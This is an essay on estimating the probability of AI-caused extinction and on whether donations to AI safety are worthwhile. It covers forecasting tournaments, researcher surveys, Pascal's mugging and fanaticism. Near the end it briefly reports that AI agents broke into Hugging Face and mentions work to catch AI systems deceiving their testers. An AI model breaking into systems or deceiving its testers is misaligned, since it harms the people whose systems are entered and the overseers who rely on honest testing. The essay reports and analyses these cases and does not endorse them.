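Participants who were best at predicting each other's answers tended to give lower risk estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This slightly favours the sceptics, but predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what an advanced AI will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up that tried harder to find the source of the disagreement. It involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their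 minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

If neither side expects to see decisive evidence before 2030, it is less surprising that talking didn't help. The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Those outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, but the similar estimates suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing.

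In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts, and on existential risk they differed mainly over forecasts and causes. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how quickly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but evidence could eventually settle disagreements of this kind.

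Anyone who wants a single number has to combine the more worried group's 20% with the sceptics' 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is about 1.5%. Statisticians defend both methods, and the choice between them changes the answer more than sixfold. The ordinary average stays close to half the more worried group's estimate whether the sceptics say one in a thousand or one in a million. That difference matters to the geometric mean, which is equally sensitive to proportional changes in either group's estimate.

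### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. Three of the questions were about language models' scores on standard tests, and one was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

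| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, giving each outcome a probability between two and four times as high as the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models lies behind all of them. Together, they probably support the experts' view of AI progress only a little more strongly than one result would, and much less strongly than the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios as if they were independent.

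This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both made mistakes elsewhere. For example, both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that current trends would continue.

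The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate quarter. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

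### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of past fires, and an astronomer can use an asteroid's orbit and a well-tested theory of gravity to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters of extinction by AI have no such record or theory, so their numbers are guesses that look misleadingly precise.

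Some people use analogies to make up for the lack of a historical record. AI might be compared to other feared technologies, none of which has wiped us out, or to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been bad for the less capable one. The first comparison suggests a very low risk and the second a high one, and we can't use past cases to decide which is more apt. The lack of a record is less of a problem for pathogens, since pandemics and laboratory accidents have happened before, although none came close to causing human extinction.

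Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions transfers to very unlikely ones. The usual scoring rule shows why. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1% loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gave it 0.01% loses almost nothing. A single forecast of 70% for something that fails to happen loses 0.49 points, thousands of times more. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record, and one who understated them all might look just as good for decades.

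#### Who answers

Surveys of AI researchers reflect only the views of those who reply. For the newest round, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. They removed people whom they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also stayed away, the median estimate would be too high.

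AI Impacts has fairly strong evidence that worried activists did not produce the result of its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. But the last finding also weakens the claim that the median represents expertise, since some respondents were giving a number for something they had hardly considered.

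Who is surveyed can clearly affect the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend a talk about the subject at Harvard. They answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and their median before the talk was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The wording and date differed slightly, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

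*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers also gave an answer of about 10%. This agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation, because language models learn from what people write, including articles about surveys like these.

#### How the question is put

The researchers surveyed in 2023 each saw one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for one limited to disasters in which people fail to control an advanced AI. The general version covers those disasters and others, so its probability can't be lower. No researcher gave inconsistent answers, since each saw only one version, but the group's answers can't all be right. Mentioning loss of control may have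 raised the estimates by making disaster easier to imagine.

A much larger effect appeared in a survey connected with the tournament. The researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold. People who say 5% may mean only that something is possible but unlikely.

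AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Also, respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. That last point is less persuasive than it looks, because people who already think the danger is high have more reason to spend time on it.

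Researchers disagree widely even when asked the same question. In the newest survey, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there is none here. A reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. That is plausible for someone who counts all future people. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, and in their calculation an eightfold difference in risk can determine whether the spending is worthwhile.

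Another reader pointed out that some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect people to notice the danger and governments to restrict AI in time. If so, citing those numbers as a reason for doing nothing would be a mistake. Williams's 70% is based on the assumption that governments won't act. Few surveys ask for one estimate that assumes government action and another that assumes none.

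### Does refusing to estimate avoid the problem?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In the same interview he called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people may have to act on a risk even when they have no reliable way to estimate it.

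AI Impacts answers critics of its surveys in the same way. Governments that rush a technology forward, or regulate it heavily, are acting on a view of the future, even if they never write down a probability. In Bostrom's example of a cave that may contain a lion, a visitor who refuses to estimate the risk but walks in anyway has acted as if it were low. On this view, a stated guess from well-informed people is better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge, because others can criticise the stated one.

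Nobody can avoid making a judgement, but this proves less than supporters of the reply sometimes suggest. A visitor who walks into the cave has judged the danger too small to outweigh the shelter, but we can't tell from this whether he would put it at 1% or one in a million. Some decisions also don't depend on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates, and they thought governments should not impose heavy burdens on people for reasons those people could reasonably reject. Requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might pass that test, since it would also help with ordinary harms, but banning the training of larger models probably wouldn't.

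An argument for putting extinction risks ahead of malaria can't rely on such policies alone, because it has to compare the danger with a benefit of known size. That comparison requires at least a rough range of probabilities, and the surveys are fair evidence for one. They show that many informed people, including many with no special interest in the subject, don't consider the risk negligible, but a donor can't use them to determine whether the probability for AI is 1% or 10%.

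### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert does have a detailed calculation, and it gives a tiny probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 paper that people should not simply adopt that probability as their own, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

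The vertical bar means "given that". An analyst usually reports only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the analysis is sound.

Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk, while the possibility that the analysis is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change that total, but having a separate team check the analysis might change it a great deal.

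Serious errors of this kind do occur. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, an American hydrogen bomb produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

The result depends heavily on the example's 1% risk of disaster if the safety analysis is flawed, and somebody has to guess that figure. Most experiments with a mistake in their safety analysis are harmless anyway. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion. So the possibility of error matters most when there was already some reason to fear the disaster before anyone did the calculation, and it doesn't make every tiny estimate meaningless.

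The same method applies to the tournament's figures for pathogens. Suppose a reader finds the superforecasters' 0.01% convincing but thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that they have missed something and that the biology experts' 1% is correct. The reader's estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, which is about 0.11%, or eleven times the superforecasters' figure.

The same correction applies to high estimates. Suppose a theorist's argument implies a 95% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. A reader thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 1% without it. The reader's estimate should then be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 39%. If the reader thinks a flaw is 95% likely, the estimate falls to about 5.7%. Arguments with many steps need this correction most. If each of Carlsmith's six premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before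 it, the chance that all six are true is 53%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 60% it is less than 5%. There may be other routes to disaster, which would raise the overall risk, but they need separate arguments.

Doubt about an argument pulls both very low and very high estimates towards what a person would believe without it, but not in equal proportion. A small chance of error can raise a one in a billion estimate ten-thousandfold. A 95% estimate can't fall below 9.5% unless the reader is more than 90% sure that the argument fails. For AI, this makes it hard to defend a risk as low as one in a billion, and equally hard to defend near-certain doom. Allowing for doubt helps little between those extremes, because the result depends on what people believed about AI before they heard the argument, and no survey or calculation has yet settled that.

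## Whether a probability can be too small to act on

Even if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance that one donation prevents it can be far smaller, because that also depends on how much of the risk everyone working on the problem can remove and how much the donation adds to their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field with $10 billion to spend can remove a tenth of the 10% risk. The field then has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing it.

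Premise 5 is easy to accept when the chance is 10% or 1%, but it is much less clear whether people should still act on expected value when the chance is one in a billion, or one in a billion billion.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. One reply is that there are many possible gods, whose infinite rewards cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) devised a case with finite stakes, where that reply doesn't work. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

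The stranger is almost certainly lying, and a bigger threat seems harder to believe, but under a standard formal version of Occam's razor the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so a thousand extra digits make it about 10^301 times less probable. But the number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes few digits to describe, and it is so large that dividing it by 10^301 hardly changes it. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would not dismiss the threat as a person would.

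*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and he isn't averse to risk. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. Pascal can then expect 100 happy days on average in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

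Pascal defends himself better earlier in the conversation. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, but when the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal says that he doubts the larger promise much more. His mistake, if he makes one, comes later, when he gives a single probability for *any* promise, however extravagant. If his credence always fell faster than the reward grew, a larger promise would never give him a reason to hand over his wallet.

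Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with the argument that a claim to control the fate of enormous numbers of people should start with a correspondingly low probability, because very few people can be in that position. Yudkowsky objected that if this "leverage penalty" is large enough to justify refusing the mugger, someone who applies it may have to go on disbelieving him even after seeing very good evidence of his powers.

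### The calculation with 10^52 lives

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk contains a calculation that resembles the mugger's offer. It assigns a 1% credence to the estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. It then considers a cut in existential risk of only 10^−20. The expected gain is:

0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs support a figure 10 billion times larger. His point holds either way, since even 10^20 is more than 10 billion times the number of people now alive.

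Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that one might also argue that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. The second argument makes the first difficult to apply, because if every large action changes the risk slightly, a donor has to know whether a project lowers or raises it by 10^−20, and nobody can judge the effects of a grant that finely.

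Hanson's penalty would remove nearly all of the 10^30 lives, but a donor who thought there was a one in a million chance that the penalty was misguided would still be left with 10^24. Bostrom's future is also easier to believe than the mugger's magic, because it rests on estimates of how much matter and energy a civilisation could reach. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Dylan Balfour, builds on this with a mugger who meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. The mugger cites research on existential risk and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's future.

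### Fifty thousand good trades

Pascal and Bostrom's donor both risk fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain modest good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting this view also has implausible consequences.

In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work.

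| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. The odds on the last ticket are close to those in Bostrom's calculation, where a 1% credence multiplied by a 10^−20 reduction in risk gives 1 in 10^22.

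Anyone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Anyone who disagrees can refuse a trade somewhere along the chain, which the pair call timidity. At that point, no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a 0.1% fall in the chance of success. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the paper, illustrates excessive caution with the example of staying at home without toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops.

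A person could also say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If the person also prefers the first ticket to the last, every ticket is worse than some other, and the devil can keep charging them to trade tickets in a cycle. Beckstead and Thomas largely set this option aside.

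They also give an argument against timidity that doesn't depend on the devil. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Engineers then modify the machine in steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the machine works, and reduces it by one in the remaining 1%. Every step seems a clear improvement. After a thousand steps, the machine saves nobody in that 1% of cases, so it offers a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, which is the exchange the timid person refused.

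### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the last ticket. He begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save a life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the nets, especially if the odds are as low as 1 in 10^100, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

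He doubts we should trust the intuition. Studies have found jurors just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one. These mistakes are a reason to distrust our feelings about small probabilities, but they don't show that the feeling about the positronium is wrong. People who round 1% down to zero ignore something that happens all the time, and nobody has made a comparable mistake about odds of 1 in 10^100.

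Wilkinson's other arguments are stronger. One is that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect. A donor might need to find out how good life was in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to buy nets or gamble. Russell (2021) examined arguments of this kind in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson has since answered Russell's objections. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives a different argument that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in full generality.

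Accepting fanaticism has strange consequences too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximised expected value would prefer the gamble to any prize it could give, and after winning would want to swap the prize for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every fanatical view, even one that doesn't use expected value.

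They also show, with few further assumptions, that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. This should worry funders of AI safety in particular. If a donor ignores malaria because a small chance of 10^52 lives outweighs it, then by the same reasoning positronium research outweighs AI safety, and a religion that promises eternal life might too. Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*.

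### Three ways to refuse

The simplest alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended this in 1714, and Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton's reason, according to Wilkinson, is that we only live once. Maximising expected value works out well on average over a long run of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet at odds of one in a quadrillion.

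Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that many people make such choices, so some of their long shots will succeed. This is a reasonable answer for odds of one in a million. But at odds of 1 in 10^22, if each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived took the bet once, the chance that any of them won would be only about 1 in 100 billion. Bets on preventing extinction also aren't independent, because if one approach to AI safety fails, it fails for everyone who funded it.

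A rule that ignores small probabilities has problems of its own. A ten-year extension of life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff, and someone who ignored every one of them would ignore the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by revising the rule to ignore only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But under the revised rule, saving one life with a probability just above the cutoff is still at least as good as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

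The cutoff is also hard for donors to apply. Suppose it is one in a million, and a million people each consider giving $10,000 to the $10 billion field described above. Each gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, so each donor ignores that chance and nobody gives, although together they would have had a 1% chance. A supporter of the cutoff can ask donors to judge their gifts as a group, but then has to explain which gifts belong together.

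Another option is to hold that value has an upper limit, a view most people have some sympathy for. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people. It suggests that we should not give up a guarantee of that society for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however wonderful the better future would be.

A simple formula shows how a limit works. Let the value of a universe with *N* happy lives be *N*/(*N* + 10^12), which never quite reaches 1. If the universe contains few other lives, saving one person adds about 10^−12. A 1 in 10^22 chance of 10^52 extra lives adds at most 10^−22, so the donor should buy nets. If distant galaxies already contain 10^30 happy lives, one more life adds only about 10^−48 and the gamble adds about 10^−40, so the donor should gamble, even though nothing on Earth has changed.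 Other formulas with a limit would give other results, but they all make the value of an action depend on what already exists elsewhere.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a limit. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they calculate that if goodness has a limit close to the value of the happy society, even a chance of about 1 in 10^22 of the worst possible future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A donor who adopted a limit on value to escape fanaticism might then want to hasten extinction because of a different tiny probability.

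Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism, though it seems a more natural response. Suppose a cautious donor values saving *N* lives at only the square root of *N*. A one in a million chance then beats saving one life for certain if it offers more than a trillion lives, instead of more than a million. The donor demands a larger payoff but is still a fanatic. Within expected utility theory, where people weigh outcomes by such a formula, the donor can avoid fanaticism only by being so risk-averse that utility has an upper limit.

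Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to show the drawback of limiting how much value an outcome can have. Tails brings an hour of misery, and heads brings 10^10 years of happiness. If 10^10 years is already close to the limit, the donor must refuse one extra second of misery on tails even if heads would then bring 10^80 years of happiness. Risk aversion may not even favour malaria nets. Someone who is cautious about wasting money will prefer them, but someone worried about how badly the world might go may want to spend more on preventing extinction, much as people buy insurance that will probably never pay out.

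### A funder's sceptical starting point

Holden Karnofsky came to the problem through his work comparing charities at GiveWell, which he co-founded. In an August 2011 blog post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he argued that a funder should combine any estimate of a project's value with a prior, meaning a belief about how good such projects usually are. The weaker the evidence behind the estimate, the closer the funder should stay to the prior.

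In the simplest model, both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. Let *m* be the average of the prior and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of how much projects vary. Let *x* be the estimate and *e* the typical size of its error. The funder should then believe that the project's value is:

(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Suppose that a $4,000 grant usually saves about one life, with a standard deviation of one. A careful study finds that project A saves three lives, with a typical error of one, and the formula reduces this estimate to two. Somebody guesses that project B saves 1,000 lives, but the guess could easily be wrong by 1,000. The formula reduces it to 1.001, so the funder should choose A. It would reduce a guess of a million lives, with an error of a million, even further, to 1.000001. On this model, an enormous guess with an equally enormous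 error is hardly evidence at all, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extraordinary projects almost impossible. Suppose instead that one project in a thousand saves 1,000 lives and the rest save one each. An appraisal passes every exceptional project, but also passes a tenth of the ordinary ones by mistake. A project that passes has only about a 1% chance of being exceptional, but a sceptical funder should still fund it because its expected value is about 11 lives, well above the two lives for project A.

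Funders can learn from past grants how often ordinary health projects are exceptional. Nobody has a comparable record for projects that prevent extinction, so people who accept Karnofsky's method can still disagree about the prior. The method is a good reason to reject a precise-looking 10^−20 reduction in risk that somebody has simply assumed, but a weaker objection to a project whose mechanism others can check, such as making laboratories safer.

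### When the odds are ordinary

Many people who work on existential risk say that none of this applies to them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s mugging* points out that people misuse the term when they apply it to high stakes alone, because a mugging also requires a very small probability. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint even though it defends ignoring some probabilities. Many informed people put the risk from AI at 1% or more, as the previous section showed, and a doctor could reasonably recommend treatment for a condition with a 1% chance of killing the patient.

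The reply works well for a government, or anyone deciding whether a field should exist, if the whole effort can remove a tenth of a 10% danger, because the decision then concerns a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. It fails if the effort can remove only a billionth of the danger.

Supporters compare a single donor's giving to voting or wearing a seat belt. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American has about a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over a decade. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, that is 1 in 10 million per trip, and most people fasten the belt anyway. But fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, and a driver makes thousands of trips, so the small chances add up over a lifetime to a risk anybody would take seriously. Accident records also show that seat belts work.

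Voting is a closer match, because an election happens once and all the voters share the result. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would leave each of 340 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,400 in expectation to the country, which easily justifies an hour in a queue, but someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would not vote.

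The comparison with voting holds for a donor whose probability is small only because many others are contributing. A donor who gives $10,000 to the hypothetical field has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference, which is a small share of a 1% chance. Even counting only people alive today, that gift would save 80 lives in expectation, so its value doesn't depend on 10^52 future people or on an extreme gamble with their lives.

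Another donor might reach the same 1 in 100 million differently, by assuming that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that the whole field has a one in a million chance of being able to prevent it, and that the grant pays for a tenth of the field's work. This donor resembles Pascal more than a voter, who knows that votes decide elections. The donor thinks the whole project will almost certainly fail, however many others give. The two gifts have the same expected value, but a donor who rejects fanaticism may reasonably treat them differently, and would then have to judge how likely it is that the field's work can prevent a catastrophe at all.

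## Whether more money can lower the risk

Many funders compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to Forbes India, the philanthropist Cari Tuna settled on these three criteria after quitting journalism in 2011 and interviewing hundreds of experts. She and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, fund more AI safety work than any other donors, mostly on the advice of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

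If a funder can put a number on each test, the numbers multiply to give the good that one more dollar does:

(good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem that 1% more resources would solve) × (% by which a dollar increases the resources)

These factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

In the earlier invented example, a $10 billion effort removes a tenth of a risk. Here the risk is that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. A donor who gives $10 million pays for a thousandth of the effort and so removes 1 part in 10,000 of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the expected death toll is 400 million, and the gift lowers it by 40,000, at $250 per life saved. In terms of the three factors, removing 1% of the risk saves 4 million expected lives, 1% more resources removes 0.1% of the risk, and 1% more resources costs $100 million. If the risk is only 0.01%,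 the same gift lowers the expected death toll by 80, at $125,000 per life saved.

A donor can compare these prices with the cost of the best work in global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the funder's bar for health grants at $100 per year of healthy life. At that rate, giving a child fifty healthy years costs $5,000. The $10 million gift matches that price if the risk from AI is 0.25%. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI gives about $3,300 a life, so someone who accepts the illustration's other assumptions can justify funding AI safety without believing the more alarming forecasts.

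The result is just as sensitive to the share of the risk that the $10 billion removes. The table gives the cost of saving one life.

| Risk of extinction | Effort removes a tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.25% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |

Surveys give some support for a figure in the left-hand column, but nothing comparable supports the "tenth". In their biosecurity cost model, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the extinction risk, which makes each dollar 250 times less effective than in this illustration. At that rate, saving a life would cost $62,500 if the risk were 5%.

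Supporters can point out that they need far less than a one-tenth reduction in the risk. If the risk is 5%, the $10 billion has to remove only 1/200 of that risk to match the health benchmark. Even this small reduction assumes that the money does some good, and critics doubt that anybody could tell whether it does.

### Success that nobody can see

Health funders can test whether what they pay for works. One grant in Coefficient Giving's announcement funds the antibiotic azithromycin for infants in Burkina Faso, because a large randomised trial found that mass treatment cut child deaths by about 14%. Efforts to prevent human extinction can't be tested in such a trial. If no catastrophe happens, funders can't tell whether the work prevented one or whether there was none to prevent.

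Humanity's survival would be weak evidence that a programme had reduced the risk. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a programme cut a 5% risk to 4.5% and that it changed nothing. Humanity has a 95.5% chance of surviving if the programme worked and a 95% chance if it didn't. If humanity survives, the donor should raise the probability that the programme worked from 50% to about 50.1%.

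Funders therefore have to judge the work by more immediate results, such as whether a method catches an AI system deceiving its testers, or whether a sensor detects a new virus sooner. Those results are evidence, but someone still has to argue that they imply a lower risk of extinction, and few outsiders check that argument for donors. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Founders Pledge is the only evaluator that assesses the impact of charities working on AI risks or pandemics, although several grantmakers work in those fields.

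Karnofsky raised the problem in 2012 in a post titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute was a small research charity, co-founded by Yudkowsky and supported by Tallinn, that was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, declined to recommend it. He thought an AI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily make a mistake. He also thought people might avoid the danger by building tools, which work out options and show them to a person, instead of agents, which act by themselves. He complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested its ideas in ways that could prove them wrong.

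The suggestion about tools has held up poorly. Companies now sell agents because customers want work done, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. His complaint about the lack of tests has held up better. In 2024 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research because it had concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its early donors may have been right about the danger and still have paid for research that did little to reduce it, although they also helped bring the subject wider attention.

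### Not knowing which way a grant pushes

Even a grant with clear results may have unknown later effects, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that the foreseeable results of an act are a tiny part of everything it causes, so people who judge acts by their outcomes hardly ever know whether they have acted well.

Greaves replied in a 2016 paper that some of this ignorance is harmless. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly changes when strangers meet, and therefore which children they conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might a child conceived if the driver hadn't stopped. There is no reason to think either result is more likely, so the possibilities cancel out. She was more worried by what she called complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them.

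AI safety work seems able to raise the risk as well as lower it. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions also makes them more useful, so companies may sell them sooner and invest more in the next ones. A public warning that AI could be immensely powerful may persuade one government to regulate it and another to build it first. In biosecurity, a study of which pathogens are most dangerous could help an attacker choose one.

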